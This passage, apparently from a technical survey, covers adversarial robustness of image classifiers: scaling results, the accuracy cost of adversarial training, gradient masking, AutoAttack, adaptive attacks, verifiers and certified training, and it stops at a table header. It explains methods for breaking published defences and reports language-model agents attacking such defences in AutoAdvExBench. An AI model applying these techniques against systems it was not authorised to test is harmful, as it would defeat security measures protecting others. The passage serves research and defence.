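| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
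| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million generated | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The result in the last row was still the best in April 2026. MeanSparse modifies the network in that row after training and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduces its accuracy to 73.10%.

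Bartoldson and colleagues reached this result by measuring how the loss depends on network size, the number of training images and image quality. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted formulas to the results. When image quality was high, the best use of extra compute was to increase network size and the number of images at about the same rate. By this standard, the 2023 record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. WideResNet-82-8 has only 79 million parameters but did almost a percentage point better with the same training compute.

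They estimate the number of arithmetic operations in training as 7,822 × parameters × images seen. For WideResNet-82-8, this gives roughly 2 × 10^20 operations if the network saw each generated image about once. The best network scored 2.1 points higher, but its training took more than 10^21 operations, at least five times as many.

The same formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. The team estimates that people also reach about 90%, and matching them would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. At that rate, 10^21 operations would take one such processor about four weeks. The prediction extends the fitted curves to a billion times more computing power, so the 3,000-year figure is not very reliable. It also assumes the training methods of 2024. But it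 suggests that scaling up the same methods will bring only slow gains.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues reported that the same wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training, a loss of 7.9 percentage points.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at 8/255 with that of ordinary networks. The robust networks average 87.49%, 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%. Much of that gap comes from older or weaker architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the mean loss is 7.59 points. For the 41 networks with an exact match, it is 7.92 points, almost the same as in Mądry and colleagues' experiment.

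The gaps vary widely around the average. The largest gap to the best ordinary classifier is 54.77 points, but it comes from a small network trained on computed bounds for verification, so it is weak evidence about PGD training. The ten networks with the highest accuracy under attack trail the best ordinary classifier by an average of 5.85 points. The gap also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, with the same budget, the mean gap to similar architectures is 17.47 points.

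The comparison by architecture is less reliable for the strongest CIFAR-10 networks. Nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel uses the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34%. The 2023 network in the table is only 2.09 points less accurate. But it trained on 50 million generated images that the ordinary network did not have, so the comparison probably understates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training.

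A chart caption in Bunzel's paper gives a range of 27–64% for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the paper's text reports a network with 75.28%. In the RobustBench table, which supplied the data, accuracies range from 0.00% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, or to 73.71% if one takes the strongest known attack on each network. The caption is probably a mistake, since it gives almost the same range, 26–64%, for ImageNet. The caption's range doesn't affect the clean-accuracy gaps.

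### Is the loss inherent?

Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) in which robustness and accuracy conflict no matter how good the training is. To see how this can happen, suppose each image has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 95% of the time. It also has 900 weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The mean of the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign indicates the right class about 99.9% of the time.

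An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can shift that mean from 0.1 to −0.1, making a classifier that relies on it wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. It can do better on unaltered images only by giving the weak features enough weight to override the strong one, which makes it vulnerable to the attack, and more data or a larger network would not change this.

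The main question is whether photographs are like this. If every image of a cat differs from every image of a dog by more than twice the budget in at least one pixel value, their neighbourhoods don't overlap, and some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The remaining difficulty is finding that classifier with limited images and a limited network.

Results with more data support this second view. In a leaderboard in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), adding external images raised WideResNet-70-16's accuracy under attack from 57.14% to 65.87% and its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. With better generated images, both figures rose again by 2023. Larger networks also improved on both measures when the data stayed the same. With 100 million generated images, moving from an 18-layer network to WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 87.35% to 88.74%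 and also raised accuracy under attack, as described earlier. If the conflict explained the whole loss, clean accuracy should have fallen as robustness improved.

With the network and the data fixed, however, improving either clean accuracy or robustness still tends to reduce the other. Weight averaging improved one but reduced the other in Pan and Yao's comparison, and on CIFAR-100 the two methods with the highest clean accuracy, SSAT and GAT, were among the weakest under AutoAttack. In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255, no robust network has matched the clean accuracy of its ordinary counterpart. The closest falls short by 0.11 points, but it blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one.

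Some of the conflict between accuracy and robustness may also come from how robustness is defined, because requiring a network to keep the original label works against correct classification when an attack has changed the object that people see. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition could reconcile the two goals. Their networks' results on RobustBench are mixed. Compared with earlier networks of the same architecture that also used a million generated images, their WideResNet-28-10 gained 1.28 percentage points in clean accuracy and 0.31 under attack, while their WideResNet-70-16 gained 0.47 in clean accuracy and lost 0.85 under attack.

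Limited data and capacity therefore cause much of the loss, probably most of it in the early networks. No one knows whether any would remain with unlimited data. A fair test would train an ordinary and a robust network of the same architecture on the same hundreds of millions of images, but VanillaBench contains no such pair.

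## Measuring a trained network with attacks and verifiers

Adversarial training does not establish the robust accuracy of the network it produces. An attack gives an upper bound on that accuracy, and a verifier gives a lower bound, when both are run on the same images with the same perturbation budget.

### A range for robust accuracy

In an invented example, a network classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack breaks 350 of these, which leaves 500 and an attacked accuracy of 50%. The tester runs the verifier only on those 500, because the others already have a known failure. The verifier proves 300 safe and times out on the other 200. Between 300 and 500 images are therefore robust, which puts robust accuracy between 30% and 50%.

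More work on the 200 undecided images can narrow the range from either side. If a stronger attack breaks 60 of them and a longer run of the verifier proves another 40 robust, the range becomes 34% to 44%. The undecided images may not split in the same proportions as the others, since the tools settle the easy cases first.

The range also applies only to these 1,000 images. If they are a random sample, sampling error widens it to roughly 27% to 53% for all images of the same kind.

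The range between a network's verified accuracy and its accuracy under attack can be very narrow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an MNIST network whose designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Their attacks lowered this to 93.96%. The network had been trained for verification and had a verified accuracy of 93.32%, so a perfect attack could break at most 64 more of the 10,000 test images. For the easier MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, the two bounds were equal.

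Most networks have no verified lower bound on their robust accuracy, so the only evidence of their robustness is their accuracy under attack. A weak attack can miss adversarial examples and make a network look more robust than it is.

### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails if the gradient is useless. In gradient masking, a defence hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a program rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 4 before the network sees it. A tiny change to a value almost never alters the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can still move a value from 120 to 128, and rounding does not undo the change.

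Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause this, along with a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker runs the defence normally to get the scores but, when computing the gradient, replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation. For rounding, it is enough to pretend that the step returns its input unchanged.
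- Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans the image. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the loop.

Masking can also happen by accident. In the earlier cat picture example, the scores were 5.2 for "cat" and 4.1 for "dog". Multiplying all scores by 1,000 doesn't change the network's answers, but it increases the cat's lead from 1.1 to 1,100. Cross-entropy then depends on e^(−1100), which a computer rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found nearly the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 network, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made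 PGD work again.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- An attack that sees only the network's outputs does better than one that uses gradients.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, although it could simply replace the cat with a dog.
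- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each sign suggests that the attack's search has failed, since a working attack should do at least as well when it has more information or more freedom. But the absence of all five signs is only weak evidence that the search worked. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs do not capture every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation when they published the list.

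### AutoAttack

Researchers often overestimated the robustness of their own defences because they tested them with badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to choose. It combines four attacks, and a classifier counts as not robust on an image if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

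One version of APGD uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and reverses the sign. If the third-highest score in the cat example is 2.0, the DLR loss is −1.1/3.2, or about −0.34. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

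The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a given wrong class and succeeds if that change is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. The measured accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that six of the networks still classified correctly, at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. Each network is named after the researchers who proposed it.

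| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang (2020) | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan (2020) | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao (2020) | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Atzmon (2019) | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
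| Mądry (2018) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

Testing with cross-entropy alone would have given Pang's network a robust accuracy of 89.48%, when the true figure was zero. FAB found no adversarial examples against Xiao's network, so the 79.28% it gave is the network's clean accuracy. Only the DLR version never failed badly, and its result was within 12 points of the best single attack's on every network. Atzmon's network is the one with the vanishing gradients, but its designers evidently tested it properly, since the robust accuracy they reported was only 3 points too high.

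### Why attacks have to fit the defence

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Xiao's network shows why. Its designers replaced the ReLU with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the others to zero. A small change to the image alters which neurons are among the k largest, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide, as the designers intended. Square Attack, which ignores gradients, did much better than either version of APGD, and that is one of the five warning signs. The measured accuracy of 18.50% was still too high, because a more persistent combination of attacks reduced it to 7.40%, as mentioned at the start.

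An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, accuracy fell to 0% for two of the defences and to 5% and 9% for two others.

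Researchers responded by testing their defences with their own adaptive attacks, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to circumvent thirteen later defences, almost all of which had passed such tests. In many cases the designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out what would beat their own.

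A common mistake was to maximise the wrong quantity. Suppose a defence includes a detector that rejects any image with a suspicion score above 1, and the attack maximises the classification loss minus the suspicion score. An image with a loss of 9 and a suspicion score of 5 totals 4, while an image with a loss of 3 and a suspicion score of 0.5 totals only 2.5. The attack therefore selects the first image, which the detector rejects, over the second, which fools the whole defence. Even a perfect optimiser would fail here, which would make the defence look robust.

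Adversarial training has the best record under this kind of scrutiny. Mądry and colleagues' network showed none of the warning signs in 2018, and AutoAttack lowered its reported accuracy by only 3 points. This record is a reason to trust attacked accuracy more for adversarially trained networks than for other defences, but it is not proof. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak against the combined system.

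There are exceptions even among the standard methods. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, cites evidence that TRADES masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. It also describes the collapse of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. Earlier tests of that defense had computed the gradients wrongly and drawn too few random samples. The review also covers an attack designed for cases where one term of the loss dominates the others, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

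### AI agents as testers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Researchers have since begun to test this with AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had language models try to break published image defences, giving them the code for each defence and usually the paper that described it. The best combination of agents broke 37% of these real defences and 87% of a set of exercises, which were known defences rewritten as clean teaching code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

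For the preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched about 612,000 papers for defences with public code and tried to run what they found. They could not get most of the code working after a few hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They warn that a successful attack on one of these does not definitively break the method, because some implementations may have poor settings. The models could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving the model the attack paper did not help much.

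These figures are for models from the first half of 2025. Later models are far better at long programming tasks, so a current agent would probably break more defences. Someone with a new defence can reasonably ask an agent to attack it. A successful attack is easy to check by running the network on the images the agent produced, but a failed one shows only that the defence survived one more attack.

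Talluri's own software chooses attacks automatically by more conventional means, and it quickly screens for masked gradients before running the attacks that need more computation. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the screening flagged had masked gradients, but this figure does not measure how many masked networks the screening missed.

### Attacks and verifiers on the same networks

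In 2021, Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 convolutional networks with a perturbation limit of 2/255, using the same 200 test images for each. They first discarded the images that the network misclassified, either unmodified or after a 200-step PGD attack. The table gives percentages of the 200 images. "One round" means a single pass of bound propagation without branching.

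| Network | Verified, one round | Verified, with branching | Attacked accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 41.5 | 53.0 | 11.5 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 50.5 | 57.5 | 7.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 46.5 | 65.0 | 18.5 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 54.0 | 63.5 | 9.5 |

CNN-B-Adv has the highest attacked accuracy of the six but only the third-highest verified accuracy. Its robust accuracy on these images could be anywhere from 46.5% to 65.0%, so the table does not show whether it is more robust than CNN-B-Adv-4 or even CNN-A-Adv-4.

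These results were a large advance at the time. The main alternative for such networks was semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimisation with tighter bounds. It took two to three hours to rule out one wrong class for one image, and Wang and colleagues estimated that 200 images would take 5,400 hours on a graphics processor. On CNN-B-Adv it had verified 32.8% of images, while β-CROWN verified 46.5% in an average of 32 seconds per image.

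The ranges were narrower for three more CIFAR-10 convolutional networks from an earlier benchmark, each tested on 1,000 images. Two had ranges of 46.3% to 48.1% and 51.6% to 55.0%. The third, a residual network, had an exact value of 24.8% because the verifier proved robustness for every image that PGD had failed to break. The range was much wider, 62.0% to 82.0%, for a small fully connected MNIST network with eight layers of 100 neurons.

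### Each image's critical budget

Two networks may have the same robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 even though one fails on most images at 9/255 and the other remains robust up to 20/255. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues therefore measured each image's critical budget, the largest budget at which the network provably classifies the image correctly throughout its neighbourhood. The verified accuracy at ε is the share of all test images with a critical budget of at least ε, so one set of measurements gives the verified accuracy at every budget.

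Bosman and colleagues found the critical budget by binary search, trying a larger budget when the verifier proved an image safe and a smaller one when it found an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, they searched 102 budgets, one brightness level apart, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of one hour per query. When queries time out, the search may only narrow the critical budget to a range. For example, if the verifier proves an image safe at 6 levels, finds an adversarial example at 14 and times out at every budget tried in between, the critical budget is known only to be at least 6 and below 14.

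For the fully connected MNIST and GTSRB networks, adversarial training clearly raised the critical budgets of nearly the whole range of images, not just the most fragile ones. Their distributions did not differ significantly between training and test images. But verification became much harder. On one small MNIST network, 69 times as many queries timed out after FGSM training as after ordinary training, and 59 times as many after PGD training.

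The convolutional networks were even harder to verify. In the table below, an image is "unsolved" if the verifier reached no answer at any budget it tried. The gap is the difference, in brightness levels, between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest known to be unsafe, averaged over the images that were at least partly solved.

| Network | Training | Unsolved images | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
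| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | Ordinary | 21.9% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | FGSM | 53.7% | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | PGD | 47.2% | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Ordinary | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | FGSM | 59.5% | 6.9 |
| GTSRB, ten layers | Ordinary | 0% | 4.1 |
| GTSRB, ten layers | FGSM | 0% | 7.4 |
| GTSRB, ten layers | PGD | 0% | 12.2 |
| MNIST, ConvMed | Ordinary | 0% | 4.1 |
| MNIST, ConvMed | PGD, budget 0.1 | 0% | 13.5 |
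| MNIST, ConvMed | PGD, budget 0.3 | 0% | 9.2 |

A gap of 11.7 levels is wider than the budget of 8 levels used in training, so verification may not show whether training worked for an image like that. Bosman and colleagues judged that complete verification needed too much computation to give dependable results for the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB convolutional networks, and left those networks out of the rest of the analysis. On MNIST, PGD training with a budget of 0.3 visibly raised ConvMed's critical budgets. Elsewhere the improvement was unclear, which they attribute partly to the width of the gaps.

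The timeouts cluster near the boundary between safe and unsafe budgets, where the smallest margin is close to zero and loose bounds help least, so undecided images are often borderline. Some queries also ran out of memory on the graphics processors, which had 11 GB each. Newer machines and verifiers would settle more of the images, but the hardware does not explain the difference between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, because both ran on the same equipment.

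### Why robust networks resist proof

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images that an attack finds. It does not train the network to be easy to analyse, so a network can be robust even when a verifier's bounds fail to prove it.

One such way is cancellation. Suppose, for illustration, that a network's margin is

m = 5 + 0.1 × the sum over j from 1 to 200 of [ReLU(xⱼ) − ReLU(xⱼ)],

where each xⱼ can vary independently from −1 to 1. The two ReLUs in each pair cancel, so the margin is always 5 and no attack can succeed. A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately uses the lower line αxⱼ for the first and the upper line 0.5xⱼ + 0.5 for the second. With the best slope, 0.5, each pair still appears to lower the margin by 0.05. Over 200 pairs that makes 10, so the computed bound is −5.

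Splitting on the sign of one xⱼ makes that pair exact and raises the bound by 0.05. The bound becomes positive only after 101 splits on every branch, which produces 2^101 cases, or about 2.5 × 10^30. A cutting plane that connected the two ReLUs in each pair would solve this toy problem immediately. In a trained network, the cancellations are partial and involve many neurons, so the useful constraints are much harder to find.

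As networks get larger, the compute needed for an attack grows roughly in line with the compute needed to run the network, whereas a verifier's worst-case running time can double with each additional undecided ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST experiments showed that adversarial training can leave far more ReLUs undecided than training for verification does.

The networks with the highest accuracy under attack are also far larger than those in the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel took from RobustBench average 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. For a typical large network in this group, a complete verifier would probably time out on most of the images that survive the attack. The two methods together would then only place robust accuracy between near zero and the accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network fits this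 pattern, since a verifier found no proofs for it.

A network with such a range may still be robust, since years of attacks on adversarially trained networks have lowered their scores only slightly, but these attacks do not prove robustness. By contrast, one small MNIST network in Bosman and colleagues' study, trained with DiffAI, which puts computed bounds into the training loss, was quicker to verify than its ordinary counterpart and had half the average gap.

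### Changes outside the trained neighbourhood

Both bounds apply only to the neighbourhood that the tester chose. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5, which overlap, but each allows changes that the other excludes. A proof for the L∞ budget covers every change with an L2 size of up to 8/255, but that is only about a sixteenth of the L2 budget.

Robustness from adversarial training transfers poorly from one type of perturbation to another. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists this among the main weaknesses of adversarial training. The L∞-trained network that Engstrom and colleagues tested on rotations and shifts is an extreme case.

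Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 networks under several norms and found that worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below the average. The same review cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 comparison of 16 networks under nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing. This result depends on the strongest settings, since any classifier fails if the permitted change is large enough.

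Measuring robustness under a new norm brings back the problem of weak attacks. The L1 size of a change is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes, so an L1 budget of 4 allows 1,020 brightness levels in total, spread over the image in any way. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to each value. An L1 attack on an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 96.91% of images without a cap and on 93.02% when no value could change by more than 8 levels. Adversarially trained networks responded to the cap much less uniformly, so there is no simple rule for converting a result under one norm into a result under another.

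Enforcing the cap after every step of the attack preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attack's success than clipping only the finished image. A tester who clips an existing attack's output to fit a new neighbourhood could therefore report very high accuracy under attack for a network with almost no robustness in that neighbourhood.

A larger budget under the same norm can be just as damaging. Croce and Hein found that JEM-10, a randomised CIFAR-10 defence, kept 47.97% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255 but 9.92% at 8/255. JEM-10 did not rely on adversarial training, but Mądry and colleagues saw a similarly sharp drop in their adversarially trained MNIST network just above its training budget.

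## Training a network so that it can be verified

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst loss in the neighbourhood, while certified training minimises an upper bound or an estimate between the two. Certified training computes the upper bound with the same kind of calculation that a verifier uses, so the weights adapt to that calculation. A verifier can then often prove the resulting robustness.

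### A loss built from interval bounds

Most methods rely on interval bounds, the simplest kind of bound propagation. The program describes each neuron's range by a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, μ is the original brightness value and r is the budget ε. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b,

new μ = Wμ + b and new r = |W| r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. In a convolutional layer, the program applies each filter to the centres as usual. It then applies a copy of the filter, with absolute weights and no constant, to the radii. For a ReLU, it works with the two ends of the range:

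l = max(0, μ − r), u = max(0, μ + r), new μ = (u + l)/2, new r = (u − l)/2.

Suppose two brightness values x₁ and x₂ are 0.6 and 0.4, and each can change by 0.1. The first layer has two neurons, A = 2x₁ − x₂ and B = x₁ − x₂ − 0.3.

| Neuron | Centre | Radius | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

If the margin is ReLU(A) − 2 ReLU(B), its centre is 0.8 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.7 and its radius is 0.3 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which proves robustness. The true minimum is 0.5, because the changes that lower A to 0.5 also make ReLU(B) zero.

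To turn these limits into a loss, the trainer puts them into cross-entropy. If mᵢ is the lower limit on the true class's lead over wrong class i, the loss is

L_IBP = log(1 + sum over i ≠ y of e^(−mᵢ)).

With two classes, the example has an interval bound propagation (IBP) loss of 0.55, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47 and the loss at the original image is 0.37. Interval bounds alone prove the image robust whenever the IBP loss is below log 2.

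Training can lower this loss through changes that don't reduce the adversarial training loss. If B's constant fell from −0.3 to −0.4, B would be off throughout the neighbourhood. An attack would find the same worst loss as before, but the computed limit on the margin would rise from 0.3 to its exact value, 0.5.

Training with interval bounds also requires only modest computation. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) built a common library for certified training and used it to compare the main methods. They estimate that a weight update with these bounds takes about twice as long as an ordinary one, which is far less than an update in PGD training takes.

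### Raising the budget gradually

Interval radii can grow rapidly from layer to layer. Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 3.75, as in the earlier filter example, and each ReLU halves the radius, as it does when its input range is centred on zero. Seven layers with six ReLUs between them then multiply the radius by 3.75^7/2^6, or about 160, so a budget of 8/255 becomes a radius of about 5 at the output.

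If the lower limit on every lead is −5, the loss for ten classes is 7.2. A network that ignores the image and gives every class the same score has a loss of only 2.3. Early in training, the easiest way to lower the loss is therefore to shrink the weights, which also removes the network's ability to tell cats from dogs.

Trainers avoid this by starting with a budget of zero, where the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss, and raising it over many epochs. The budget usually grows exponentially for the first quarter of this phase and linearly after that. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also follows this schedule. The first version of IBP training, from 2018, needed hundreds of epochs for this phase. Later work shortened it with initial weights that keep the radii under control. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues raise the budget during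 80 of 160 epochs at 2/255 and 120 of 240 at 8/255.

The original method also shifted the weight gradually from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss. Later researchers dropped this step as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found that it was important for getting the best results from the older methods.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with a tighter bound does not necessarily produce a better network. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output, but at 8/255, Mao and colleagues obtained a verified accuracy of 32.59% with CROWN-IBP and 35.28% with plain IBP. Methods that use tight relaxations throughout have also generally done worse than IBP.

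One explanation is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise. Linear bounds need a lower line for each undecided ReLU, and a common rule chooses a slope of 1 if the input range lies mostly above zero and 0 otherwise. When the midpoint of the range crosses zero, the slope jumps, and the computed loss can jump too. The gradient does not capture this jump. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

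The other explanation is that a bound's tightness matters less at the start of training than at the end. IBP training changes the network until its interval bounds are fairly tight. For the IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained at 2/255, interval bounds alone proved 54.22% of the test images robust. A complete verifier raised this only to 55.99%, and attacks showed that at most 56.10% could be robust.

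This fit comes from severely restricting the weights. The same architecture reached 91.27% clean accuracy with ordinary training but only 67.49% with IBP.

The paradox does not always hold, however. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead of IBP in CTBENCH, and its lead grew when Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods more thoroughly. One CROWN-IBP network reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% verified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for an IBP network. Some of the apparent advantage of loose bounds therefore came from poor settings for the methods with tighter bounds.

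### Combining attacks with bounds

PGD underestimates the worst-case loss and interval bounds overestimate it, so newer methods combine the two. The combined estimate may still be too low, but the final guarantee is valid because it comes from a sound verifier run on the finished network.

SABR applies interval bounds to a small part of the neighbourhood. It first runs an attack, then places a small box around the image the attack found, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the neighbourhood. The training loss is the IBP loss over this box. In CTBENCH's settings, the box reaches 0.3 brightness levels in each direction for 2/255 and 5.6 levels for 8/255. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds and restrict the weights less, but they leave more of the neighbourhood uncovered.

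TAPS splits the network into two parts. It computes interval bounds on the first part's outputs, which gives a box of possible hidden values, and then runs PGD inside that box to find values that raise the loss of the second part. The interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS is slow because it runs a separate attack for each class. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box instead of the whole neighbourhood.

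Expressive losses have a setting α that moves them continuously from the attack's loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1. The simplest, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

(1 − α) × L_PGD + α × L_IBP.

CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP and described in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), averages the margins before computing the loss. In the two-neuron example, the attack finds a margin of 0.5 and the interval bound is 0.3. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP uses a margin of 0.4 and gets a loss of 0.513, while MTL-IBP averages the two losses and gets 0.514.

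Mao and colleagues set α to 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Lowering α raises clean accuracy. Verified accuracy also rises at first, then falls sharply once the network becomes too hard to verify.

Robustness proofs for these networks depend on branch and bound. At 2/255, interval bounds alone proved 12.12% of the test images robust for the SABR network and 0.62% for the MTL-IBP network. The complete verifier proved 63.61% and 64.41%, respectively. Apparently, a small contribution from interval bounds during training is enough for a good verifier to prove many images robust, even if the bounds alone prove few.

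The most recent methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which adds a term to CC-IBP that keeps the outputs of the new network's last hidden layer close to the teacher's. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack term in MTL-IBP with one that trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image.

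The teacher's probabilities also set a finite target for the lead of one class over another. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the ideal lead of "cat" over "dog" is log 8, or about 2.1. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling however large the lead becomes. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, which may help training.

### Results on CIFAR-10

All the networks in this table use CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional design with more than 10 million parameters. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training. All figures are percentages. The CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six runs, the AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues, and the rest come from CTBENCH.

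| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
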